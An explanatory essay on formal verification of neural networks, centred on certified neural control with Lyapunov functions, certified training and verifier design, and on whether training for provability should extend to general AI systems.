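# Designing learned systems for verifiability: what certified neural control suggests for general AI

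## What it means to prove something about a learned system

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which training sets from data or by trial and error. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and it is hard to read off the weights, so engineers mostly learn what a network does by testing it on many inputs and counting the mistakes. Formal verification applies the methods computer scientists use to prove that a program meets its requirements to the trained network. The result covers every input in a stated set, including those nobody tested.

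Proving things about learned systems has worked unusually well in neural control. Researchers train a network to steer a physical system, such as a pendulum or a drone, together with a second mathematical object that a computer can use to prove that the steering works. Some now train the network with the later proof in mind. Whether developers of general AI systems, including language models, should do the same depends partly on what such a proof consists of.

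### The parts of a proof

*Sciduction* (2012), a paper on automated verification, describes a verification problem in terms of a system, its environment and a property. The system may be an image classifier or a controller, the part of a machine that reads its state and chooses its next action. The property must be an exact statement, usually called the specification, and it must hold over a given set of inputs or states.

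*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a very small example. The system is the function f(x) = x, the inputs are all numbers within 0.1 of 1, and the specification requires an output of at least 1. The claim is false because the input 0.99 gives an output below 1, and one such counterexample is enough to disprove it. Larger problems have the same form. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on an annual contest between verification programs, defines a problem as a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. A typical problem takes a single image, lets every pixel vary slightly, and requires that the label stay the same.

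A classifier's label depends only on the network and its input, so a proof about the label doesn't need to describe the surroundings. Whether a drone will return to hovering also depends on mass and gravity, so a proof that it will needs a description of these, called a world model, and is only as good as that model. One benchmark in the 2026 contest concerns a controller for a two-dimensional quadrotor, a simplified drone. Its proposers replaced the equations of flight with a small network trained to approximate them, so a successful proof is about the approximation. Running the verifier for longer will not show how much of the proof carries over to a real drone.

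A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the specification holds for every input in the set. A certificate is a mathematical object that, if valid, implies the desired property. It is easier to check than to find, just as multiplying two large primes is easier than recovering them from their product. Many proofs don't need a certificate, but certificates are nearly indispensable in control because the specification covers an unlimited future, and no program can follow infinitely many trajectories to the end.

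### A worked example

*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) uses the example of a system whose state is a single number x, the distance from a target at zero. At each step a controller picks an action u, and the next state is x(next) = 2x + u. With u = 0, the deviation doubles at every step, so a deviation of 0.001 passes 1,000 after twenty steps. If the controller instead applies u = −1.5x, the next state is 2x − 1.5x = 0.5x, and the deviation halves at every step. This halving is a property of the closed loop, which is the controller and the thing it controls, taken together as one system that evolves in time.

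A simulation would confirm this for only one starting point, such as 8, which goes to 4, 2, 1 and so on. To cover all starting points at once, control engineers use a Lyapunov function, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. This is an energy-like function of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step until the target is reached. In this example, V(x) = x² works. It is zero at zero and positive elsewhere, and after one step it becomes (0.5x)² = 0.25x², which is less than x² for every x except zero. Every trajectory is a chain of single steps, so this inequality covers all trajectories without simulation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) make the same point about much harder systems in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*: a check over all states in a region requires no reasoning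 about multi-step trajectories. Here x² is the certificate, and checking it took only a line of algebra, although finding it took an idea.

Suppose a neural network π(x) replaces the controller, whose only adjustable constant so far is −1.5. The condition that V must fall becomes (2x + π(x))² < x², which means −3x < π(x) < −x for positive x, with the inequalities reversed for negative x. We now have to prove that the network's graph stays between the lines −3x and −x at every point of the stated range. If it doesn't, x² fails as a certificate. Another function may still work, which is one reason to search for the controller and the Lyapunov function together.

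Motors have limits, so *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) cuts off its controller's output at a minimum and a maximum value. If we likewise limit u to the range from −1 to 1, then at x = 0.9 the formula gives −1.35, which is cut to −1, and the state moves to 0.8, then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15. From x = 1.1, even full effort moves the state to 1.2, then 1.4, then 1.8, and it keeps moving away from the target. The set of starting states from which the system is sure to reach the target is called its region of attraction, which here is everything strictly between −1 and 1. No other controller with the same limits could enlarge this region, because at x = 1 the strongest available push only holds the state where it is.

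The region that a verifier certifies is often smaller than the true one. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on a leading verifier, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) require V to fall by at least a fixed fraction κ at each step, over a set of states that the system never leaves. The example meets this condition with κ = 0.75 when u has no limits. When u is limited, the condition holds only up to about 0.95 on either side, even with κ = 0.1, and the certified region stops there. The size of the certified region matters as much as the existence of the proof. Shi and colleagues observe that training could satisfy the Lyapunov condition trivially by shrinking the region to almost nothing, so they add a term to the training objective to prevent this.

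### Proved, refuted, unknown

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists three verdicts a verifier can return: holds, violated and unknown. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. A sound verifier is also complete if it correctly returns "holds" or "violated" in every case. Soundness is indispensable, because a "holds" from an unsound verifier is little better evidence than a clean test run. The contest's scoring reflects this: it awards 10 points for a correct verdict and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong verdict. The proposers of one image benchmark also kept some problems with known counterexamples, about 18 per cent of the total, to catch verifiers that report false properties as proved.

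Many of the faster verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute limits on a network's output that provably hold but may be looser than the true limits. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining networks' decisions, describes how this can lead a verifier to return "don't know" for a property that is true. *Vehicle* (2022) notes that after such a failure, it is unknown whether a counterexample exists.

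For the system x(next) = 2x + u, Long and colleagues consider the controller that minimises the total of x² + u² over time, with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later costs count for less. At a discount factor of 0.75, their formula gives u = −1.5x, the controller from the example. Controllers of this family are stable for discount factors above one third, but an established stability test, a set of matrix inequalities, certifies them only above 0.809. The test therefore fails to certify a controller that halves the error at every step. It fails even though, in one dimension, every candidate function it uses is a multiple of x² and so a valid Lyapunov function. A more lenient test, which lets V rise for a step as long as a weighted average over two steps falls, certifies controllers down to 0.623, including this one. A failed proof depends on both the system and the verifier,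 so it does not by itself show a defect in the system.

Counterexamples are easier to check, because anyone can run the network on one. When two tools in the contest disagree, Ladner and colleagues require the tool that reports a violation to produce an input that breaks the specification. However, many verification algorithms model the network with exact real numbers, whereas computers round, so the verdict for an input very close to the boundary can depend on the software that runs the network. Strictly speaking, a proof from such an algorithm is about the mathematical function, which the running program approximates very closely.

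### Designing for verifiability

Designing for verifiability means choosing a system's architecture, training objective or parts so that a given verifier can prove a given property with a practical amount of computation. The definition is deliberately relative to the verifier and the property, because a network may be easy for one verifier and intractable for another, or easy to prove stable and hard to prove fuel-efficient. Usage has not settled, but Li and colleagues describe "verification-aware" training algorithms and Shi and colleagues describe "verification-friendly" models, both meaning something close to this.

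Proving that a system meets a specification is different from testing it against one. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) describe the usual practice for safety-critical systems, in which engineers specify the desired behaviour and use simulation to search for disturbances that make the system violate it. This search is useful, and the verifier in Li and colleagues' tutorial typically begins with one, because finding a counterexample quickly avoids the work of attempting a proof that would fail. But a search that finds no violation covers only the points it checked. Even if a thousand sampled points on the graph of π(x) all lie inside the wedge, the graph could still leave the wedge between any two of them.

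Post hoc verification means trying to prove a property of a network that has already been trained and can't be changed. The theorem is the same as in designing for verifiability, and often so is the verifier. But if the proof fails, an auditor can only look for a better proof, while a designer can also change the network. Long and colleagues do both. They first certify controllers already produced by ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), then train controllers jointly with their certificates.

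Other engineers leave the learned part unproved and guard it while it runs. *Automata based validation techniques* describes run-time verification as checking the current execution against the specification. A common arrangement adds a simple backup controller that takes over when the system nears an unsafe state. Safety then depends on the monitor and the backup, so the network can remain opaque. In the example with limited action, the monitor has to hand over control before x reaches 1, because after that no backup can recover the system. Someone must still prove where that boundary lies and that the backup works inside it. The two approaches combine readily because engineers can design the backup for verifiability.

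A robust network, meaning one that behaves well when its inputs shift a little, can still be hard to verify. The 2026 contest provides evidence of this in a benchmark of small vision transformers (image networks with an architecture related to that of language models). The proposers removed every image for which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a misleading change of pixels, and every image that a basic verifier could settle easily. Enough remained to draw 100 images for each of two networks. On these images the networks withstood every attack that the proposers tried, but a basic verifier could not easily prove that they always would. Shi and colleagues report the same difficulty in control, where training on counterexamples often removes the noticeable ones but leaves a network on which the final proof is slow.

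The idea that a proof should shape the design of what it verifies is decades older than its use on neural networks. In the late 1960s, most work on program correctness started from a finished program. According to *Correct by construction* (2018), the only method then available for structured programs, Tony Hoare's, was hard to use in practice. In *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (1968), Edsger Dijkstra instead started from a specification and derived a program to meet it. He argued in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970) that how far one can establish a program's correctness depends on its internal structure as well as its behaviour. He concluded that programmers should stop seeking methods for arbitrary programs and keep to a class of "intellectually manageable" ones. Whoever writes the proof along with the program,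 he promised, "will produce program and proof with less effort than programming alone". In *The Humble Programmer*, he advised programmers to ask first what a convincing proof would look like, then write a program that fits it. The parallel with neural networks is only partial, because Dijkstra's programmer chose every line, whereas training settles on weights that nobody reads. Dijkstra also spoke only of "a great number of small programs" when he later took stock of what such methods had achieved, in *Formal Techniques and Sizeable Programs*.

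### The argument from control to AI in general

Dijkstra's principle and the results in control together suggest an argument about learned systems in general. An open-ended model here means one with no fixed task and no limited set of inputs, such as a general language model.

1. In neural control, proofs became possible when researchers trained controllers for them.
2. The cause of this success is not peculiar to control.
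3. Open-ended models have the other things that a proof needs: an exact specification, a stated set of inputs, and a model of the surroundings.
4. So developers should train open-ended models for proof too, instead of auditing them afterwards.

The first premise is a causal claim, and dates alone cannot establish it. Verifiers also improved over the years in which certified controllers appeared, and a faster verifier would help certify controllers of every kind. Supporting the premise requires comparisons that keep the verifier and the physical system fixed and vary only the training.

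Control has several advantages that count against the second premise. Shi and colleagues assume that the equations of motion are known, and they note that current work on this task commonly deals with systems that have few input dimensions. The Lyapunov condition also reduces a claim about all future time to a condition on a single step. If training for proof succeeds only under these conditions, the lesson is limited to settings that share them, but it should apply more widely if the training changes the network in a way that any verifier of the same type can use.

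The third premise looks the weakest. A chatbot has no target state at zero, and nobody has an equation like 2x + u that describes the people who talk to it. Dijkstra answered an earlier version of this objection. Critics said proofs were impractical because in real life nobody knows completely what a program has to do. He replied that they had confused "exact" with "complete", since some broad requirements can be exact even while the full list is incomplete. His reply shows that a partial specification can be worth proving, but someone still has to find one that is both exact and worth having for an open-ended model.

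Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion does not strictly follow, because "should" also requires two assumptions. The first is that the proof is worth any performance lost by training for it. The second is that provers will not become strong enough to verify networks trained in the ordinary way. If they did, auditing networks after training would be enough.

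## Neural control: proving a finished controller and training one to be proved

Dai and colleagues cite the standard result that a system is stable in Lyapunov's sense if and only if it has a Lyapunov function. Such a function therefore exists for any finished controller that works, but finding it and then checking it over a whole region of states is hard. If the first premise of the argument is right, training the controller for proof should remove much of this difficulty. Attempts to prove finished controllers show how great the difficulty is.

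### Certificates for finished controllers

Reinforcement learning usually produces a candidate certificate as a by-product. Many algorithms learn a value function J(x), an estimate of the total discounted cost the controller will incur from state x. Like a Lyapunov function, J is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. A Lyapunov function must also fall at every step, and whether J does so depends on the discount factor γ. J(x) equals the cost of the current step plus γ times J at the next state, so J falls exactly when (1 − γ)J(x) is smaller than the cost of the current step. This condition is easy to satisfy when γ is near 1. When γ is smaller, later costs count for less, and J can rise even while the system is on its way to the target.

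In the example x(next) = 2x + u, Long and colleagues use a cost of x² + u² per step. At γ = 0.75, the optimal controller is u = −1.5x, which has a cost of 3.25x² at each step and a total discounted cost of J(x) = 4x². This controller halves the state at each step, so J falls from 4x² to x² after one step. J is therefore a valid Lyapunov function here, as is x² itself. Yet the controller fails the established matrix test, which Postoyan and colleagues published in 2017, because the test works only for γ above 0.809.

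The controller is fine, but the method of finding a certificate needs repair because it doesn't use the controller's formula. Its inequalities therefore have to hold for every possible action, including u = 0, which has zero control cost. In this example they reduce to the condition 4.236 × (1 − γ)/γ < 1. Here 4.236x² is the undiscounted value function, an upper bound on J, and the 1 comes from the cost of the state alone. At γ = 0.75 the left side is 1.41, so the test fails. With the controller's own figures, 4 in place of 4.236 and 3.25 in place of 1, the condition would hold comfortably.

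Long and colleagues fix this by looking further ahead. Their two-step test weights V after one step by 0.77 and V after two steps by 0.23, and has a threshold of 0.623. Longer windows lower the threshold toward 1/3, the true limit of stability. These tests help an auditor because they leave the controllers unchanged.

The same idea carries over to neural network controllers. Long and colleagues take a finished policy and its value function and train two further networks. One adds a correction to the value function, and the other chooses the weights for a window of future steps. They tested this on a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so it must swing back and forth to gather speed, and on a cart that has to swing a pole upright. The windows were 15 and 20 steps long. For the pendulum, the decrease condition held at all 10,000 test states under policies from three different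 algorithms. For the cart, it held at all 1,000,000 test states under policies from two algorithms. The third algorithm's policy could not stabilise the cart from some starting states.

These are checks on samples, although the paper's title refers to certifying. If a million independent, uniformly distributed samples show no violation, we can be 95 per cent confident that violations fill less than about three millionths of the space. That is good evidence about a typical starting state, but proving stability requires more, because the system can get stuck at an unwanted resting point even if violations there fill almost no space. Long and colleagues also leave out a small ball around the target, since learned policies often settle near the target instead of on it. They say that formally verifying such policies, together with the learned weights and certificates, is still hard with existing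 tools. A long window makes this harder, because the verifier has to bound every intermediate state as well as the last.

The advantage of the sampled certificates is that they cover the pendulum at every angle, including hanging straight down. According to Long and colleagues, earlier work could usually verify stability only in a small neighbourhood of the upright position, too small to contain a full swing-up.

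In the second half of their paper, Long and colleagues train the controller and the certificate together and do obtain formal proofs. To keep verification manageable, they fix the weights in advance and look at most three steps ahead. The more lenient three-step certificate roughly doubled the certified region for a pendulum compared with the one-step version (from 42.9 to 89.6). It enlarged the region by about a tenth for a path-following vehicle (from 21.8 to 23.9) and for a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane (from 103 to 114). Verification took longer with three steps. Every controller in this comparison was trained jointly with its certificate, so the results show the effect of the multi-step condition but not of joint training.

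### Joint training from 2019 to 2024

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) was an early example of counterexample-guided training for this task. A general-purpose solver searched for states that violated the Lyapunov condition, and training continued on those states until the solver found no more. The certificates were neural networks, but Dai and colleagues describe the controllers as linear and the systems as simple. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that the method didn't properly require the controller to hold the system still at the target. The guarantee is therefore unsound, because the target might not be a resting point.

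Dai and colleagues (2021) were, to their knowledge, the first to train a neural controller together with a neural Lyapunov function and prove the result. They used piecewise-linear networks, which a mixed-integer program can represent exactly, with a binary variable for each neuron that might be in either of two states. The solver returns the worst violation of the Lyapunov conditions, if there is one. They tried two training methods. The first adds the counterexamples to a growing training set, and the second adjusts the weights directly to shrink the worst violation. On a small region of the pendulum's states, the first method took 8.4 seconds on average and the second took 224. On a three-dimensional quadrotor with 12 state variables, the first had not finished after five days, while the second took 65.7 hours.

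Training for proof did not make these controllers worse than the classical alternative. The planar quadrotor reached its target from 9,996 of 10,000 random starting states with the neural controller, and from 8,078 with a linear quadratic regulator, the standard optimal controller for linear systems. The regulator failed largely because it commanded more thrust than the rotors could produce, and Dai and colleagues observe that it succeeds in many of these cases if the thrust limits are raised. The comparison shows that a provable controller can perform well, but it doesn't include a neural controller trained purely for performance.

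The mixed-integer program could also handle the physics only if it was piecewise linear, so Dai and colleagues first trained a network to imitate the equations of motion. In *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, Wu, Clark and colleagues (2023) instead computed certified bounds on the real equations and searched for counterexamples with a gradient-based method that took less computation. Their results included a model of a vertical take-off aircraft. According to Shi and colleagues, a later team found a problem in the implementation for that aircraft, and training no longer worked after the fix. In both this case and the 2019 one, the fault was outside the proof itself, so a better verifier would not necessarily have exposed it.

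That later team, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), noticed in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* that earlier methods were stricter than necessary. Those methods required V to fall throughout a box of states, but certified only the largest level set of V that fitted inside the box. States in the corners had to satisfy the condition but gained no guarantee from it. Yang and colleagues require only that, at each state in the box, either V falls and the next state is still in the box, or V is above a chosen threshold and the state lies outside the region they want to certify.

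Their example is a point in the plane that moves a tenth of the way towards the origin at each step. V is the squared distance from the origin, and the region is the square from −1 to 1 in both directions. Every point that starts in the square stays in it and converges to the origin. The older recipe certifies only the disc of radius 1, with an area of about 3.14, while the new condition certifies the whole square, with an area of 4. The controller, V and the physics are the same in both cases.

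Yang and colleagues also removed the slow solvers from the training loop. They used a gradient-based search to find counterexamples and ran the verifier, α,β-CROWN, only after training. This let them take on a harder problem, output feedback, in which the controller doesn't receive the full state. For example, it might receive a pendulum's angle but not its speed, so a second network, called an observer, must estimate the rest. The proof must then cover the true state and the estimation error together. Yang and colleagues give what they believe are the first such proofs for neural controllers with neural observers.

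### Training on the verifier's own bounds

The methods described so far train only on individual counterexamples. Shi and colleagues add the verifier's certified bounds to the training objective and split difficult regions of the state space into smaller ones during training. The table compares their results with those of Yang and colleagues. In each cell, the first figure is for counterexample-guided training and the second is for certified training. The pendulum and path-tracking rows are for the versions with stronger actuators.

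| System | State dimensions | Verification time | Training plus verification | Volume of certified region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s → 1.8 s | 8.9 min → 1.7 min | 239 → 505 |
| Path tracking | 2 | 39 s → 3.0 s | 13.1 min → 3.4 min | 18.3 → 20.8 |
| Pendulum, output feedback | 4 | 94 s → 5.3 s | 8.8 min → 11.9 min | 6.26 → 12.2 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h → 49 s | 1.24 h → 1.51 h | 3.29 → 54.4 |
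| Planar quadrotor, output feedback | 8 | 8.9 h → 0.8 h | 9.02 h → 2.8 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ → 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

For the planar quadrotor, verification became about 80 times faster and the certified region grew 16-fold. With output feedback, verification became 11 times faster and the region grew 164-fold. Shi and colleagues also took 16 seconds to certify the take-off aircraft on which the earlier training had failed.

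Some of the speed-up comes from reusing work done during training. Shi and colleagues split the state space into small subregions during training, then give these to the verifier. If the verifier starts from scratch, the quadrotor takes 144 seconds instead of 49, which is still far below 1.1 hours. With output feedback, verification from scratch had not finished after 12 hours. The region being certified is much larger than the one Yang and colleagues verified in 8.9 hours, so the two times aren't directly comparable. But on this system, the hardest, the result depends on giving the verifier the subregions from training as well as the trained network. The tutorial by Li and colleagues reports only a fivefold speed-up from certified training on the planar quadrotor, so it is clearer that certified training speeds up verification than by how much.

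Faster verification does not always shorten the whole job. For the quadrotor with full state information, training time rose from 8.1 minutes to 1.5 hours, so the total went up slightly. With output feedback, where verification had taken most of the time, the quadrotor's total fell by about two thirds. An engineer who needs a single proof of a medium-sized system may save little time with certified training, though the proof will cover a larger region.

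The certified region for output feedback has a volume of only 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, but the whole box of states that Shi and colleagues considered has a volume of only about 0.001, so the region fills roughly 0.1% of it. The 164-fold gain in volume is a real improvement, but less dramatic than it sounds, because it is equivalent to making the region 1.9 times as wide in each of eight dimensions.

The certified share of the box shrinks quickly as systems grow, from about 88 per cent for the two-dimensional pendulum to 8 per cent for a cart-pole with four state variables and 1 per cent for the six-dimensional quadrotor. This is partly because the larger systems use quadratic Lyapunov functions, whose level sets are ellipsoids, and an ellipsoid that just fits into an eight-dimensional box fills less than 2 per cent of it. Shi and colleagues also set lower targets for the region's size on the larger systems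 so that training would succeed.

Training for proof can also fail. In their 2025 work on two-stage training, Li and colleagues ran several methods five times each with different random starting weights. On a pendulum with a weak motor, the method of Yang and colleagues succeeded in three of the five runs, and an earlier version of certified training succeeded in two. On the cart-pole, which has four state variables, certified training succeeded once. The two-stage method succeeded in all five runs on both systems. Its first stage shapes V using Zubov's equation, whose solution approaches 1 at the edge of the true region of attraction, and its second stage removes counterexamples. The gap between the two methods on the cart-pole suggests that reliable recipes for this kind of training are recent.

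### Building part of the proof into the certificate

Training can pursue all the Lyapunov conditions at once, but an engineer can also choose a form for V that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere for any weights, and then prove only that V decreases. Yang and colleagues do this by adding a term that grows with distance from the target. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) examines how much the choice of form matters by varying the certificate while keeping the physical systems and the controller's architecture fixed.

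One of their candidates is a Polyak-Łojasiewicz network, or PLNet, whose output always lies between two multiples of the squared distance from the target, so it can't become flat or arbitrarily steep. On the pendulum, its certified region averaged 132 over five runs, compared with 40 for an ordinary network and 60 for a fixed quadratic function. It also passed verification at the first attempt in every run, whereas the ordinary network needed an average of 5.4 rounds of training and verification. Both networks took about the same total time, a little over four minutes.

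The limits on steepness seem to matter more than guaranteed positivity, which doesn't explain this result on its own. When Ledesma Martin and Pauli took an ordinary network, clipped its negative values and added a small distance term, the average region fell to 25 and the number of rounds rose to 9.4. With the lower limit held constant, the tightest upper limit they tried gave the largest region on both systems, although they warn that training can fail if the limits are too tight.

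The plain quadratic function is a strong competitor to the neural certificates. It has no weights to train, so the controller only has to learn to make a given function decrease. It passed verification at the first attempt in every run on both systems. On the path-tracking vehicle, the PLNet had a slightly larger region at first, 13.6 against 12.1. Ledesma Martin and Pauli then extended the proofs outwards, ring by ring, without further training, until verification failed. The quadratic function's region grew to 56 and the PLNet's only to 24. On the pendulum, the PLNet had the larger region, 821 against 324. With only two systems, both two-dimensional, it is too early to say which form is better in general.

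These proofs leave out a small neighbourhood of the target, where the required decrease approaches zero and rounding errors become important. Ledesma Martin and Pauli acknowledge that the proofs therefore don't establish convergence to the exact target. At best, under further conditions, they show that the system ends up close to it.

### How large the proved systems are

Full stability proofs relative to the actual equations of motion currently reach about eight state dimensions for neural controllers. In the eight-dimensional case, only four dimensions describe the quadrotor, and the other four describe the observer's errors. The controllers are also small, with eight neurons per hidden layer in Shi and colleagues' work and 177 adjustable constants in total in Ledesma Martin and Pauli's.

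The computation needed for the proof grows much faster than the system. Shi and colleagues' verifier had to examine 12 subproblems for the pendulum with a strong motor, 154 million for the planar quadrotor and 2.7 billion for the quadrotor with output feedback. They say that their work, like earlier work, is limited to low-dimensional systems, and they expect that verification may fail for fundamental reasons when a system has too many dimensions. They suggest splitting the range of values inside the network as well as the range of states.

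Systems that evolve continuously rather than in discrete steps are even harder to verify, because the verifier must also bound the slope of V. In 2025 experiments by Li and colleagues, a full proof for the four-dimensional cart-pole took 21 hours. For the six-dimensional quadrotor, they spent 58 hours proving only that the system stays in a certain set once inside, which doesn't imply that it settles at the target. They had no proof for a 12-dimensional quadrotor. More than a million simulated flights from inside the proposed region all converged, but longer searches often still found states that violated the Lyapunov condition.

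Dai and colleagues' solver completed a proof for a 12-dimensional quadrotor, but the proof was about a network that imitated the drone's equations. That network's mean squared error was around 10⁻⁴, about a hundred times that of their smaller examples, because a more accurate network would have been too large for the solver. When they simulated the drone with the real equations, V sometimes rose, which the proof rules out for the imitation. The drone still reached its hovering position every time, so the evidence that the controller works with the real equations again comes from simulation.

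All of these proofs also assume a known model of the system's dynamics. Most treat time as a series of short steps, typically a twentieth or a hundredth of a second. Yang and colleagues allow for uncertainty about the starting state but not for gusts of wind or noisy sensors. But Li and colleagues' tutorial gives a version of the Lyapunov condition for disturbances of limited size, so it is easier to allow for disturbances than to do without a known model.

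### What the comparisons hold fixed

The first premise concerns only training, but between 2019 and 2026 researchers also improved the verifiers and the statements to be proved.

The choice of verifier alone can greatly reduce proof time. Li and colleagues gave the same kind of proof task for their trained controllers to α,β-CROWN, which they had extended to handle slopes, and to dReal, the solver used in many earlier projects. For a standard two-dimensional oscillator, dReal took almost 11 hours and α,β-CROWN took 4 seconds. On the cart-pole, dReal returned no verdict. The speed-up on the oscillator, about 10,000-fold, is larger than any in the table above and required no change to the training.

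The comparison between Shi and colleagues and Yang and colleagues isolates the effect of training fairly well, because both use the same physical systems, the same network architectures and, apart from the inherited regions, the same verifier. This is good evidence that how a controller is trained affects how long its proof takes and how much the proof covers. But both methods train the controller jointly with its certificate and with the Lyapunov condition in view. The result therefore supports one way of designing for verifiability over another, but doesn't show how well an auditor could verify a controller that somebody else had trained for performance alone.

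Direct comparisons of that sort are rare. The closest is an experiment in which Li and colleagues removed parts of their two-stage method. After the first stage alone, every simulated trajectory of the cart-pole converged, but none of the runs passed formal verification. When they added the second stage, which trains on counterexamples, every run passed. The system and the verifier were the same, and only the training differed. When they used the second stage alone, without a nearly working controller from the first, even the simulated trajectories failed to converge.

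This is the best support for the first premise, but it is easy to read too much into it. In the runs without the second stage, a simple gradient-based search also found violations, so the certificates were wrong at some states and the verifier correctly rejected them. The controllers may still have been stable throughout the region. An auditor would keep the controller and look for another certificate, a step the experiment doesn't include. The experiment shows that a controller that passes every simulation can come with an invalid certificate, and that further joint training can fix this.

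Long and colleagues study both fixed and jointly trained pendulum controllers in one paper, but their results don't supply the missing comparison between the two. The fixed policies come from one benchmark and have certificates checked on samples, while the jointly trained controllers come from another and have formal proofs with much shorter windows. A difference between them could be due to the task, the certificate or the standard of evidence.

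Ledesma Martin and Pauli's training procedure already includes the setup that a fair test would need. They first train a controller to imitate a classical one, then hold it fixed while they fit a Lyapunov function to it, and finally train both together. They run the verifier only after the last phase. Running it on the fixed controller, after putting as much extra effort into fitting its Lyapunov function as the joint phase receives, would show how many of these controllers had to change before they could be proved.

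## Why training can make a proof easier to find

The comparisons in control show that training affects how easy a proof is to find, but they don't show why. The reason matters because the argument's second premise is that the cause of the success isn't specific to control. At least five separate effects contribute, and some are much more specific to control than others.

### Two networks that compute the same function

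Whether a network is easy to verify depends on the network, the property, the set of inputs, the verifier, and the time and memory available. *T4V*, a study of image classifiers by Lin, Ivanov and colleagues, measures verifiability as the fraction of test images for which one verifier finishes its proof within a time limit. The limit is 60 seconds for handwritten digits and 120 seconds for small colour photographs.

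Two networks with identical outputs can differ in how easy they are to verify. For example, suppose we want to prove that the function |x| is at most 1.5 for inputs from −1 to 1. This is true because the output never exceeds 1. Many networks are built from an operation called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the "sum network", or as 2·ReLU(x) − x, the "difference network".

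The simplest verifiers use interval bounds. They compute the range of each term separately and then add the ranges. In the sum network, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie in [0, 1], so the output lies in [0, 2]. In the difference network, 2·ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2] and −x lies in [−1, 1], so the output lies in [−1, 3]. The output provably stays inside these bounds, but both are looser than the true range of [0, 1], and neither is tight enough to prove the claim.

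Branch-and-bound cuts the set of inputs into pieces and computes new bounds on each, until every piece satisfies the claim.

| Inputs | Bounds for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | Bounds for 2·ReLU(x) − x |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [0, 2] | [−1, 3] |
| [−1, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [−1, 2] |
| [0, 0.5] | not needed | [−0.5, 1] |
| [0.5, 1] | not needed | [0, 1.5] |

Two pieces are enough to complete the proof for the sum network, while the difference network needs three: [−1, 0], [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1]. On [0, 1] the difference network computes 2x − x. The interval method combines the largest value of 2x, at x = 1, with the largest value of −x, at x = 0, although x can't be both 1 and 0 at once.

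A stricter claim widens the gap. Proving that the output is at most 1.1 still takes two pieces for the sum network, but six for the difference network. The output is also at most 1, but the verifier can never prove this for the difference network. The last piece, which ends at x = 1, always has an upper bound of 1 plus its own width, however narrow it is. The verifier would keep halving that piece until its budget ran out and then return "unknown".

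With a better verifier, the two proofs are equally easy. As Li and colleagues explain, α,β-CROWN uses straight lines as bounds instead of fixed numbers. On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) never exceeds (x + 1)/2, so the difference network's output is at most (x + 1) − x, and the x terms cancel to leave 1. The sum network gets the same bound, and neither network needs splitting.

However, better bounds don't solve the problem for every network. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that the error can be arbitrarily large for some networks, even with methods that bound several neurons together. A designer can't always make the bounds exact, either. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) cites a proof that ReLU networks cannot represent the class of convex piecewise-linear functions, which includes |x|, in a way that makes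 interval bounds exact. But training can usually make a network easier to verify. As Lin and colleagues point out, networks tend to have far more weights than their task requires, so many different networks do the task about equally well, and training can favor one that is easy to verify.

### Training on points and training on boxes

Counterexample-guided training makes this choice only indirectly. In Ledesma Martin and Pauli's version, the program regularly draws random states from a region slightly larger than the one it has to certify. From each state, a gradient-based search moves towards states where V rises the most. The program adds any violations to a store and continues training on a mixture of old and new states. A verifier then checks the whole region, and any further counterexamples go into the next round of training.

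This procedure trains only on single points. The sum and difference networks agree at every point, so a loss calculated from their outputs is the same for both, but a loss calculated from their interval bounds differs. If the claim is that the output is at most 1.5, the bound exceeds that limit by 0.5 for the sum network and by 1.5 for the difference network.

Training can reduce such an excess because the bound is differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change in each weight would alter it. The calculation consists mostly of multiplications and additions, like the network itself. Li and colleagues call this a practical advantage over solvers such as dReal.

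Shi and colleagues apply the idea to whole regions of states in CT-BaB, short for certified training with branch-and-bound. They first express the Lyapunov condition as a single number, which is positive only at states that violate it:

g(x) = min{ρ − V(x), D(x) + E(x)}

The region to be certified is the set of states where V is below the threshold ρ. D(x) is the amount by which V at the next step exceeds (1 − κ)V(x), or zero if V falls by at least the required fraction κ. E(x) is how far the next state lands outside the box of states under study, or zero if it stays inside. The minimum expresses the either-or condition that Yang and colleagues introduced, so a state outside the region passes automatically.

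Training then goes as follows.

1. The program cuts the box into a grid of smaller boxes, 46,336 of them for the six-dimensional quadrotor.
2. For each small box it computes ḡ, a certified upper bound on g. If ḡ is zero or less, every state in that box passes.
3. It adjusts the controller and V together to lower the average of max(0, ḡ + ε) + λ·max(0, g* + ε) over the boxes. Here g* is the worst violation that a gradient-based search finds in the box, and ε is a small constant meant to leave a margin. A further term penalises regions that are too small.
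4. After each pass through the boxes, it halves every box whose ḡ is still positive. It tries a cut along each dimension and keeps the one that gives the two halves the lowest total loss.
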